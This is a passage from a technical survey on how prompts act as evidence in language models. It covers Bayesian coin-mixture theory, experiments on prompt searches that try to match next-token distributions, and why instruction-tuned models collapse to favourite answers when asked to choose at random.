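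This idea extends to Solomonoff's mixture, an ideal predictor that includes every source a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can calculate it exactly. Because it includes all the computable switching sources, a suitable prompt can bring it as close as desired to any given computable distribution. But the prompt may have to be very long, and its length grows with both the accuracy required and the length of the continuation. Nobody knows whether a short prompt would always be enough. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the ideal predictor's main guarantee, which is that its total expected squared error stays within a bound proportional to the length of the true source's shortest program, however long the text. The paper also examines how much of this guarantee survives in networks that only approximate the ideal.

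Most prompts narrow the posterior, but an unlikely one can widen it. Suppose that 99% of the training coins are fair and 1% always land tails. After seven tails in a row, the always-tails coin has a weight of about 56%, so the posterior has gone from nearly certain to almost evenly split between the two types of coin.

### Why the best prompt can look wrong

If a prompt is evidence, the best prompt for a target need not resemble that target. Wenliang and colleagues studied a model trained on equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one with probability 0.7. They found that the prompt that best makes the model act as a 0.7 coin is all heads, rather than a string with about 70% heads.

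Each head is 3.5 times as likely from the 0.7 coin as from the 0.2 coin, and each tail is about 2.7 times as likely from the 0.2 coin. Three heads and two tails therefore give odds of only 6 to 1 for the 0.7 coin, and the model predicts heads with probability 0.629. Five heads give odds of 525 to 1 and a prediction of 0.699. The prediction stays below 0.7 because training included no coin with a higher bias. A model trained on all biases equally would predict 0.86 after the same five heads. If the prompt can have at most ten flips, the best prompt for making that model match a 0.7 coin over the next ten flips is 7 heads and 3 tails. If only one more flip follows, 6 heads and 2 tails are better, because the model then predicts heads with probability (6 + 1)/(8 + 2), which is exactly 0.7.

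A 0.6 coin is harder to imitate for the model trained only on 0.2 and 0.7 coins. After one tail and two heads, it predicts heads with probability 0.611, and after five of each, 0.598. Both predictions come from putting about 80% of the weight on the 0.7 coin and 20% on the 0.2 coin. If the model then generates a long sequence, it will look like a 0.7 coin in about four runs out of five and like a 0.2 coin in the other, but hardly ever like a 0.6 coin.

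Wenliang and colleagues also had models imitate players of a game with two slot machines, ranging from random to expert. They wanted an eight-move prompt that would make the model play well on new machines. Recordings of expert play worked less well than a prompt in which the player tries one machine, wins nothing, switches to the other and then wins every time. Expert recordings had to be about four times as long to match this prompt. Staying with a machine that always pays is strong evidence of skill, while real experts also explore, which makes them harder to tell from weaker players.

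Even an exhaustive search, which is feasible here because there are only two tokens and the prompts are short, often picks the wrong prompt if it judges prompts on a limited sample from the target. In the example with the 0.2 and 0.7 coins, suppose prompts have up to five flips and the sample consists of single flips from the target. By Wenliang and colleagues' formula, the search finds the best prompt for about 65% of samples of 10 flips, 55% of samples of 100 and 68% of samples of 10,000, so more data can make the search less reliable before it helps. The predicted probability of heads is 0.699 after five heads and 0.697 after four, so a sample with slightly too few heads is enough to change which prompt the search picks.

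Such an error barely reduces accuracy, because the runner-up is nearly as good. It matters more to people who try to learn something from the winning prompt. Wenliang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and the small Gemma-3 model on film reviews and compared prompts that another model had written. For GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prompts for both positive and negative reviews. The search needed about 1,700 reviews to find one of the best prompts half the time, whereas prompt optimisers typically use about 200 examples.

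### Do large language models behave like this?

The coin models trained only on the kind of data the theory describes. Large language models train on text whose sources nobody has listed, and instruction tuning then optimises them for something other than prediction. Many experiments have therefore compared large language models' predictions with Bayes' rule, with mixed results.

Small networks trained for a specific prediction task can come very close to optimal predictions. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) trained a transformer with 2.8 million parameters to predict a function's values from examples, with the function drawn from one of two families. The entropy of its predictions was within 0.01 bits of the optimum. Leading commercial models moved in the right direction on the same tasks, but their errors were about 55 times as large. That figure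 is rough because it relies on partial probabilities and small samples.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. If the order of the flips carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's own simulated flips should not change its later predictions on average, since they contain no new evidence. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this condition in some settings. The test found few violations over short continuations, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. This drift matters for the two-coin problem, which also appears only in long sequences.

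Other work finds that prompts do act as evidence, but with the wrong strength. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave open models of up to about 12 billion parameters either a sentence stating a coin's bias or a list of example flips. The sentence had little effect on base models, which still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%. Example flips shifted that probability roughly as Bayes' rule would from a prior biased towards heads, though even 100 examples did not fully produce the right bias.

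Gupta and colleagues got a better fit by assuming that the models give older flips less weight. In their formula, the counts of heads and tails shrink by a factor γ before each new flip, so the total evidence never exceeds about 1/(1 − γ) flips. γ was 0.88 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, equivalent to about 8 flips, and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version, or about 2. With so little evidence retained, no number of example flips could firmly establish the coin's bias, so they couldn't reach even the single-coin target. But the sequences behind these estimates switched from a 0.75 coin to a 0.25 coin halfway through, and giving older flips less weight is sensible when the coin can change. Instruction tuning lowered γ for Llama and Gemma but raised it from 0.69 to 0.91 for Mistral.

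*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven instruction-tuned models with the same Beta posterior over 100 flips of a coin with a fixed bias. The smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger ones responded more to the evidence, but often went too far towards 0 or 1.

Instruction tuning can also weaken the effect of examples. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested three model families on tasks where the prompt has to override what the model would otherwise predict, such as predicting one person's opinions from their earlier answers. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. They suggest that tuning may create very strong priors. This fits the Bayesian account, since a strong prior takes more evidence to shift, but they did not test this explanation against the alternatives. *Belief Dynamics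 Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives more direct support for the Bayesian account. It models examples in a prompt as evidence about hidden concepts, and correctly predicts that behaviour changes along an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, slowly at first and then suddenly.

These departures from Bayes' rule weaken both halves of the theory. The proof that no prompt reaches the two-coin mixture assumes an ideal predictor with a uniform prior, so it does not apply to GPT-6 or Claude. The guarantee that a long enough prompt reaches any single coin does not apply to them either. The theory still gives a reason to expect trouble when a target calls for a source, or a mixture of sources, that ordinary text gives little evidence for.

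Models can weigh evidence more accurately when they reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models play a guessing game about animals and classify invented proteins from experimental results. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated posteriors exactly when a formula existed, and with code they closely approximated those without one. A model that can do this doesn't have to rely on its layers to weigh the evidence implicitly, and it could also calculate the right weights for a mixture described in a prompt. But it may calculate that the weights should be even and still not choose each coin in half of the runs.

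## Which distributions have prompt searches reached in experiments?

Several groups have searched for prompts that make language models produce chosen outputs. Short prompts can usually make a plausible token the most likely one. Matching a whole next-token distribution is harder, especially one that spreads probability over hundreds or thousands of arbitrary tokens.

### Making one token come first

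In control theory, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models are controllable. The softmax never gives a token zero probability, so a model always has some chance of producing any text, however small. The researchers therefore set a stricter standard, which requires that for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model almost certain to produce it. They counted a sentence as meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text on the internet.

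Soatto and colleagues prove that a user can control the last few tokens of a conversation only if the earlier text can produce every possible next output, whatever the most recent tokens are. This control is guaranteed if changing a single token can produce every next output, with each choice of token giving a different one. They conclude that well-trained models are controllable, but they assume that such models behave in roughly this way. Testing that assumption would take an exhaustive search, which they call impossible in practice.

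Bhargava and colleagues instead searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that, placed in front of a Wikipedia snippet of 8 to 32 tokens, made the model output a chosen token next at temperature 0. They built prompts of up to three tokens one token at a time, starting from the end, by trying every vocabulary entry in front and keeping the best. For longer prompts, they used greedy coordinate gradient, a method known from attacks on safety training. In each of 34 rounds, it used gradients to list 128 promising replacements for every position, ran the model on 768 prompts with one token swapped, and kept the best of them. The table shows how often they found a working prompt.

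| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| the token that really came next | 97.16% | 98.64% | 97.00% |
| one of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.39% | 85.49% | 85.71% |
| a token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46.43% | – | – |

The second row covers only 25 snippets (10 for Falcon-40b), each with 75 targets. In the third row, a token's original rank hardly predicted how long a prompt had to be to make it the most likely next token. Prompts of four tokens or fewer were enough for some of the tokens that were originally least likely.

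A shortage of prompts can't explain the failures in that row, because specifying one of Falcon-7b's 65,536 tokens takes 16 bits and a ten-token prompt can carry 160. The output layer is also unlikely to be the cause, because language models rarely have tokens that no hidden state can rank first. The remaining explanations are that no prompt makes the layers below produce the required hidden state, or that such a prompt exists and the search missed it.

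Making a token the most likely is a much weaker aim than matching a distribution. A prompt that makes A the most likely token may give it a probability of 0.98 or 0.51, or even 0.01 if the rest is spread thinly enough over the other tokens. A ranks above B whenever its logit is higher, but a 70:30 split between them requires a logit gap of 0.85. Any token that can be the most likely is so across a region of hidden states, whereas a complete next-token distribution normally determines a single hidden state.

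### A bound for one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues also prove that short prompts cannot make a single attention layer produce certain outputs. If a prompt receives a share s of the attention at some position, the layer's output there changes from y to (1 − s)y plus s times an average over the prompt.

Suppose the desired output points in a particular direction, and let y⊥ be the part of y at right angles to it. The prompt must cancel (1 − s)y⊥. Its own contribution has a length of at most sM, where M is the greatest length of a vector that one prompt token can contribute. For a prompt of k tokens, s/(1 − s) is at most k·e^α/g, where α is an upper limit on the attention score of a prompt token and g is the sum of the exponentials of the scores within the existing text. No prompt of k tokens can therefore produce the desired output if

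|y⊥| > k · M · e^α / g

The right-hand side grows in proportion to k, so the theorem excludes less as prompts get longer. If the tokens of the prompt and the text have vectors of the same maximum length, then |y⊥| is at most M, and g is at most e^α times the number of tokens in the text. The theorem then can't exclude anything unless the prompt is shorter than the text. The prompt usually has to be much shorter, because α is based on the worst possible alignment between tokens. The theorem also applies only to one layer's output vector, which is several steps before a next-token distribution.

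### Searching for a whole distribution

Wang and colleagues pursued the harder aim in *Distribution Prompting*. For each target, they chose an entropy, then adjusted random logits over the whole vocabulary by gradient descent until the distribution's entropy was within a small margin of the chosen value. They built several targets at each entropy from 0 to the maximum, log V (where V is the vocabulary size), in steps of 0.05. The tokens that received the probability were arbitrary.

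Wang and colleagues then searched for a five-token prefix that minimised KL(p‖q), where p is the target distribution and q is the model's output distribution. The soft search adjusted the prefix's five vectors by gradient descent. The hard search moved through the prefix from left to right, choosing at each position the vocabulary token that would reduce the KL most according to a linear estimate from the gradient. It repeated this until the loss settled. A hybrid search used real tokens at some positions and free vectors at others. Runs lasted at most 500 passes and ended early after 20 without improvement. They ran each search from five random starts and kept the result with the lowest KL.

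In GPT-2, Llama3.2-1B, Falcon-7B and Llama3-8B, the KL divergence between the output and the target rose with the target's entropy up to a point and then fell. On Llama3.2-1B, soft prompts matched low-entropy targets almost perfectly. The KL divergence was highest for targets of moderate entropy, where the output's entropy exceeded the target's. Hard prompts generally did worse than soft ones, and hybrid prefixes improved as more of their positions became soft. Changing the prefix length affected the losses slightly but didn't change the shape of the curve.

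Most distributions that a user would request are among the easier ones to match because their entropy is low. A 70:30 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits and a fair die has 2.6 bits, while the maximum for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is 17 bits. However, the near-perfect matches came from soft prompts rather than typed text.

### Why moderate entropy is the hardest

Wang and colleagues suspect that the transformer architecture or the softmax causes the hump in the curve, but they leave the question open. They reject training as the explanation. Learning from texts in which one particular token comes next could favour concentrated outputs, but difficulty would then rise steadily with entropy instead of falling again. Models with random weights, which have had no training, also show the same hump.

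The measure and the size of the hidden state explain much of the curve. The KL divergence of a target p from the uniform distribution is log V − H(p), so a target with an entropy of 16 bits is only 1 bit away from a uniform output, whichever tokens it favours. At low entropies, the model only has to raise the probabilities of a few tokens. At intermediate entropies, it has to pick out hundreds or thousands of arbitrary tokens, and the hidden state has too few dimensions to do so.

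The size of this effect can be estimated roughly with random embeddings. If d = 2,048 (the width of Llama3.2-1B), V = 128,000, and the target divides the probability evenly among m random tokens, then for large m the best hidden state improves on a flat output by only about d/(2m) nats.

| Tokens sharing the probability | Entropy of target (bits) | KL of a flat output (bits) | Lowest KL of any hidden state (bits) |
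|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 11.0 | about 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 7.0 | about 5.6 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 5.0 | about 4.6 |
| 16,384 | 14 | 3.0 | about 2.9 |
| 128,000 | 17 | 0 | about 0 |

The last column has the same hump as the experiments, although the calculation involves no training, attention or search. The calculation also explains the excess entropy. KL(p‖q) heavily penalises an output that gives almost no probability to a token in the target, so the best output spreads its probability widely. For the target with 1,024 tokens, the best output puts only about 5% of its probability on those tokens and has an entropy of about 15.6 bits, compared with the target's 10.

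Trained embeddings aren't random, and the targets in the experiments did not divide the probability evenly, so only the shape of the calculated curve applies to the experiments. Still, the output layer alone can produce a hump, so it is a strong candidate for the cause. The calculation doesn't show how close the soft prompts came to the lowest possible KL.

### Dominant tokens and targets made by models

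Two targets with the same entropy can differ greatly in difficulty. Wang and colleagues built a second set of targets in which a few chosen tokens, which they call outliers, hold nearly as much probability as the entropy allows. With an entropy of 8 bits and a vocabulary of 128,000, for example, a single token can hold about 59%, with the rest spread evenly over the others. At middle entropies, targets with outliers gave lower losses than the random targets, and the improvement was greatest with a single outlier.

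The output layer could also explain this. With random embeddings, a hidden state that points along the outlier's embedding produces a distribution within about 0.02 bits of this target, because the other tokens' logits stay almost equal. An even split among 256 tokens also has an entropy of 8 bits, but no hidden state produces a distribution closer to it than about 3 bits.

Distributions that a language model had produced were also easier to reach. Wang and colleagues took 100 of the targets that Llama3.2-1B had produced from random token strings and paired each with a random target of the same entropy. Hard-prompt searches with 25 starts per target reached lower losses on the model's own distributions than on the random ones, and the loss depended little on entropy. The lower losses are expected, because the string that produced each of the model's distributions is a perfect prompt for it.

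The researchers ran a better test by randomly reassigning the same probabilities to different tokens, so that the targets no longer came with a known prompt. Soft prompts still did better on these shuffled targets than on the random ones, especially at moderate entropy. Language models usually give a few tokens far more probability than the rest, and shuffling preserves these outliers, which may be the only reason the shuffled targets are easier.

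Llama3.2-1B could also imitate other models' distributions better than it could imitate random targets of equal entropy. To transfer a distribution, Wang and colleagues kept the tokens that both vocabularies contain and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1. They infer that language models' outputs share some underlying property. This could be the same skewed profile or a tendency for different models to group the same tokens together. Comparing the transferred targets with shuffled copies would help to distinguish these explanations.

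An appendix tests a target closer to a practical request, an even choice among 100 words of one kind (nouns, proper nouns, verbs or adjectives). On Llama3.2-1B and two small Qwen2.5 models, soft prompts did best on adjectives. In every comparison, the instruction-tuned version of a model had a higher loss than the base version. With d = 2,048, the rough formula for random embeddings predicts that about 84 tokens can share the probability equally, so an even choice among 100 words may already be hard for the output layer to produce. That limit doesn't explain the gap between base and tuned models unless tuning changed the output matrix a lot.

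### Three possible causes of a failed search

A search that ends with a high KL divergence has failed for at least one of three reasons. The output layer may be unable to produce the target distribution, there may be no prefix that leads to a suitable hidden state, or the search may have missed a prefix that works. The experiments on random targets don't distinguish between these causes.

A simple control would isolate the output layer: drop the prompt and optimise the hidden state itself. KL(p‖softmax(Wh + b)) is a convex function of h, so it has no false minima, and gradient descent with suitable steps approaches the lowest possible value. Call the resulting distribution q*. For any output q that a prompt produces,

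KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖q*) + KL(q*‖q)

This identity is exact because, at the minimum, p and q* have the same average output embedding. Since log(q*/q) is a linear function of that embedding plus a constant, it also has the same average under p and q*. No prompt can remove the first term. The second term comes from the prompt or the search or, in models that normalise the hidden state, from the restriction on the hidden state's length.

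One could divide the second term further by running the prompt search on q* and on targets that a known prefix of the same length produces. Any loss on those targets is search error. If the search reached them but still missed q*, the layers below would be the leading explanation, though q* might be reachable but harder to search for.

Nobody appears to have published this control for prompting targets, although several studies are similar. Basri and Jacobs examine what random and trained output matrices can do for the most likely tokens, without prompts. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* optimises vectors added to the hidden state just before the output layer, to raise a reward while staying close to the original model. It notes that such vectors generally can't produce the ideal distribution. Izzo's experiment fitted free hidden vectors and the output matrix together, so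 it doesn't measure the limit of an existing matrix.

The search algorithm probably explains part of the gap between hard and soft prompts. The hard search that Wang and colleagues describe chooses each token using a linear estimate, while greedy coordinate gradient runs the model on hundreds of candidates before choosing one. A stronger algorithm might lower the hard-prompt losses considerably.

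*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) found a similar gap with a different kind of target. It searches for 20 tokens that, at the end of a prompt, push a model's activations towards a chosen state, here one that makes it answer in German. With 20 free vectors instead of tokens, Gemma-2-2B answered in German for 29 of 30 prompts and Qwen3-1.7B for 28, well above the rates for real tokens. The paper attributes the gap to the discrete search. But the free vectors show only that the model can reach the desired state, and there may be no string of 20 real tokens that takes it there. Getting closer to an activation target also doesn't always bring the intended output. At twice the steering strength, Qwen3-1.7B's count fell to 21, largely because it often returned nothing.

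The gradient compression that Godey and Artzi measured also affects soft-prompt searches, because the gradient for a soft prompt passes through the same output layer, but it removes nothing the search could have used. W is fixed during a prompt search, and the layer removes only the part of the correction that no small change of the hidden state could achieve.

### What ordinary requests reach

Searches like these need access to gradients, but a user normally just makes a request. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measures what ordinary requests to a model achieve, using only its inputs and outputs. The method draws requests at random from a chosen distribution, records a property of each output, and divides the range of that property into N bins. If a bin has probability at least p under these requests, m independent samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m,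 so the chance of missing at least one such bin is at most N(1 − p)^m. With ten bins, 104 samples give 95% confidence of finding every bin whose probability is at least 5%. To estimate which values are reachable from at least 90% of starting conversations, the method repeats this from many such conversations and keeps the values it reaches from all of them.

In the main experiment, the user asks for a story with a target formality between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scores the story's formality. After each attempt, the user reports the score and says whether the story was too formal or too informal. Without examples in the request, none of SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

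A model could produce every level of formality without matching the level requested each time. Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the range, but even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing a level at random. By contrast, Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly accurate when asked for an even or odd number, or for a string of 1 to 10 characters.

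Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) argue in *Controllable AI* that feedback can govern a system that nobody fully understands, as it does in jet engines and chemical plants. In the formality experiment, feedback enlarged the range that models covered, but they often overshot the requested score even though each message contained both that score and the actual one. Telling a model its error therefore does not guarantee that it settles on the target.

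A bin that these samples miss is rare under the chosen requests, but some prompt may still reach it. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input reaches the requested formality values, including both ends of the scale. They also state that the guarantees do not extend to other requests or starting conversations. The largest language model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about GPT-6 or Claude.

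The test measures a property of each individual output. A model passes if it writes an even number when asked for an even number and an odd number when asked for an odd number, but it may still be unable to write even numbers in 70% of runs. The same method could test this ability by measuring the share of even numbers over 100 repeated runs. With 104 requests, that would take 10,400 runs for each starting conversation.

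## Why do models fail to choose at random, and what repairs it?

Repeating a request for a random choice is the simplest way to test whether a prompt controls an answer distribution. Many instruction-tuned models do badly, each giving one answer almost every time. Training, rather than the output layer, causes most of the failure. A user can get around it by changing the source of the randomness.

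### Favourite numbers

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) sent each request to GPT-4o 200 times at temperature 1. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of runs. When they asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of runs, and when they asked for a coin flip, it answered heads in 85%. When the request ruled out 42, GPT-4o never gave that number, but it answered 37 in 52% of runs.

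Stating the proportions did not stop the model from repeating a single answer. Asked for 70% A and 30% B, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 runs. When 1 and 5 were supposed to be equally likely and 2, 3 and 4 were forbidden, it answered 1 every time. For each of the five uneven targets of this kind, one answer made up at least 98% of the runs. When asked for 30% A and 70% B instead, GPT-4o answered B in all 200 runs, so the stated probabilities affect only which single answer appears.

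Other models have other favourites.

| Model | Most frequent number from 1 to 100 | Share of 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% |

GPT-5.4 came much closer to a fair draw than the other models. It produced 59 different numbers in 200 runs, where a fair draw would produce about 87, and it missed a 70:30 target by a total variation distance of 0.13.

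### A gap that temperature cannot close

Jang and colleagues also examined the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned to the possible answers. When the prompt included no proportions, A's logit exceeded B's by 6.5. When the researchers asked for 70% A and 30% B, the gap grew to 14.75. A 70:30 split needs a gap of only 0.85, so the instruction moved the distribution further from the target.

With a gap of 14 nats, B has less than one millionth of A's probability. Giving A and B the right ratio would take a temperature of 14/0.85, or nearly 17. OpenAI's interface allowed at most 2 for this model, and at that setting B's probability is still only about 0.1%. Some targets had smaller gaps. For a three-way choice with proportions 50:30:20, the gap was 3.75, but the leading answer still came up 98% of the time.

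Truncation is not the cause either. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the distributions of 18 lines of open models with and without top-p truncation at 0.95. Truncation typically moved the distribution only 0.035 further from uniform.

### What instruction tuning changes

Ansari's figures contain no sampling error because he calculated the probabilities directly, which is possible for short answers when the model's weights are available. For each number, he multiplied together the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the model stops after them. Without the last factor, the figure for 1 would include runs that go on to write 17. He then added the results for the number with and without a leading space.

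In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that gave usable answers, the tuned model was further from a uniform choice among the numbers from 1 to 30. For OLMo-2-7B, the total variation distance from uniform was 0.063 in the base version and 0.520 in the tuned version. For Gemma-3-4B, it rose from 0.135 to 0.966, just below the maximum of 0.967, because the tuned model answered 17 almost every time. The base version chose 17 slightly less often than a uniform choice would, so tuning did not exaggerate an existing preference for it. Tuned models also almost never chose either end of the range, and they avoided multiples of 10. People have favourites too, but weaker ones. In studies that Ansari cites, 28% of 1,770 people said 7 when asked for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind.

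Jang and colleagues also found that tuned models matched stated target distributions less closely than base models did. The total variation distance from the target, averaged over five targets including a fair coin and a 70:30 split, rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the tuned one for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. Even the base models were not good samplers, since all three missed both uneven five-way targets by 0.3 or more.

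OLMo-2's developers published the model after each stage of training, and it got worse at choosing at random with each stage after the base model. The average distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. More training does not by itself have this effect, since a version of Qwen2.5 with continued pretraining on code and no instruction tuning scored 0.168, slightly better than the Qwen2.5 base model.

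One weakness of the comparison is that base models received three worked examples in the prompt and tuned models did not. A further experiment removed this difference by using the same prompt throughout. The researchers took the change that tuning had made to each weight and added different proportions of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125% of it.

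The output layer does not make this failure unavoidable, since tuning does not change its dimensions and the base version of OLMo-2-7B comes close to an even spread over 30 numbers. Tuning also does not make every target harder to match. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B came within 0.02 of the 70:30 split, which its base version missed by 0.15.

It is less clear why tuning concentrates the answers. Preference training usually maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The optimal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is its reward. If one number earns 0.5 more reward than another and β is 0.1, the logit gap between them grows by 5, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 150. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that such small differences in reward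 are common because human raters tend to favour familiar text. Preference training can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo-2 got worse in the first stage of tuning, before any training on preference data, and the Mistral model's developers describe no preference stage.

*The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, reports that the markers chat software puts around each message narrow a tuned model's outputs, even at high temperature. In the experiment with partial tuning, however, the fully tuned models still did badly without those markers. OLMo-2 scored 0.317 without them and 0.321 with them, while Qwen2.5 showed a larger difference, scoring 0.459 without them and 0.540 with them. Developers can also retrain models for diversity, as *PRISM* (2026) does, but this can't be done by prompting.

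### The same coin in four languages

Some tuned models flip a coin almost fairly in some languages but not in others. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had seven models that accept both text and images flip a coin 50 times in each of four languages, with reasoning switched off (*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*). GPT 5.1 split 84:16 in English and 54:46 in Chinese, but gave the same side 98% of the time in Spanish. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same side every time in Chinese and split evenly in Spanish.

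With 50 flips, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a result of 54:46 fits both a fair coin and a 60:40 one. If the bias varies widely across models and languages, a few of the 28 combinations will also land near the middle by luck. Still, the results count against any claim that tuned models can't produce an even split, because the same weights gave a roughly even split for one wording and nearly always the same answer for another.

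Irrelevant details can have just as large an effect. When the researchers asked for a random choice among four pictures of the same rose, one of them slightly blurred, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the blurred one in 44 of 50 English runs. They also report that more capable models collapse more severely, but this trend is based on only seven models, and GPT-5.4's results in the other study suggest the opposite.

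Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Jang and colleagues tested models released in the second half of 2026, and Ansari used older open models. Their figures may not hold for GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5.

### Describing works where choosing fails

Jang and colleagues tried ten ways of asking GPT-4o for the same five targets. Eight asked for one random answer per run, and two asked for a description of the distribution.

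| What the prompt contains or asks for | Average TV from target |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's past errors | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear instructions | 0.48 |
| The same report, about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Explicit warning about the bias | 0.52 |
| 20 example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Written procedure with a random number | 0.48 |
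| List of 20 answers in the right proportions | 0.03 |
| The probabilities themselves | 0.03 |

A written procedure failed to produce a 70:30 split because GPT-4o's "random" numbers covered too narrow a range. GPT-4o was told to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. It applied this rule correctly in every run, but all 200 numbers lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

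The lists of 20 look random, but ten lists for the same target had nearly the same order, so GPT-4o was laying out items in the right proportions instead of drawing each one independently. With only one item per list, the distance for a uniform choice from 1 to 5 rose back to 0.60.

Describing these targets is easy because the prompt states the proportions and the model mostly has to copy them. The contrast shows where the failure lies, but it is weak evidence that models know distributions accurately. Survey questions test that knowledge better because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

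### The sampler, the prompt or a tool

A network calculates the same logits each time it receives the same text, apart from rounding differences. Any other variation between runs of one prompt must come from the sampler's random numbers or from a tool that returns something random. The sampler's numbers are random enough, but they have almost no effect on the output when one token has nearly all the probability.

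At temperature 0 the sampler uses no random numbers, so a fixed prompt gives one output. Ansari compared two machines that store numbers in different formats and found that the most probable answer differed in 8 of 125 cases, where two answers were almost tied. This variation is a side effect of the arithmetic, and nobody can use it to set how often each answer appears. Without a tool, the only other way to vary the output at temperature 0 is to change the prompt.

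Suppose the user's software picks prompt xᵢ with probability λᵢ and sends it. Over many requests, the answer distribution is

P(a) = Σᵢ λᵢ · P(a | xᵢ)

A user who sends prompt i with probability λᵢ can produce any mixture of the prompts' output distributions by choosing the λᵢ. If there are m possible answers, any such mixture needs at most m prompts, by Carathéodory's theorem. If each answer has a prompt that produces it with probability at least 1 − ε, the user can get within total variation distance ε of any target distribution by sending each answer's prompt with that answer's target probability.

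For example, GPT-4o answered A in 200 of 200 runs when asked for 70% A and 30% B, and B in 200 of 200 when the percentages were swapped. A program that sends the first request with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3 should therefore get almost exactly 70% A and 30% B. This method works at temperature 0 and, like averaging over intermediate texts, gets around the softmax bottleneck.

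Mixing prompts cannot produce an answer more often than the best single prompt for that answer does, so if no prompt produces it more than 10% of the time, no mixture will either. Mixing also requires the user to know the target proportions, and it leaves all of the choosing to the software.

### Varying the wording

Random changes of wording can help even when the user doesn't know the target. Jang and colleagues tested this on simulated survey respondents. They had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys as each of 100 invented people, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. In a smaller test with 50 repeats, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of 100 pairs of person and question. The average total variation distance between the simulated and real answers was 0.46. Matching the invented people to those who had answered each question did not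 help.

The proposed repair, prompt perturbation, randomly assigns each request one of 36 combinations of four answer orders, three question phrasings and three positions for the description of the person. This reduced the distance to 0.36 with the same number of requests. In a trial on 13 questions, changing only the order gave 60% of the improvement and changing only the phrasing gave 56%, while random spaces, punctuation and opening words gave 13%.

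Almost any added spread brings a collapsed distribution closer to a real one, so the lower distance alone does not show that the new answers are realistic. Better evidence is that, across 25 questions, the correlation between the simulated and real Democrat-Republican gaps rose from 0.57 to 0.68.

Prompt perturbation weights every wording equally, whatever the target distribution, so it suits uniform targets better than uneven ones. If a model always picks the first option, shuffling the options makes its choices exactly uniform, but to get A 70% of the time, the user would have to put A first in 70% of requests. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 50 paraphrases with shuffled options, and found that the method worked well for uniform targets and worse for uneven ones.

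### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

A user who needs only the overall proportions can ask for them directly. In the survey experiment, GPT-4o was asked once per question to describe the distribution of answers. Its descriptions had a distance of 0.22 from the real results, less than half that of the simulated respondents. Even on the 25 questions it described worst, its descriptions were closer to the real results than the simulated respondents were, at 0.34 against 0.49. If a simulation needs individual answers, software can draw them from the described distribution.

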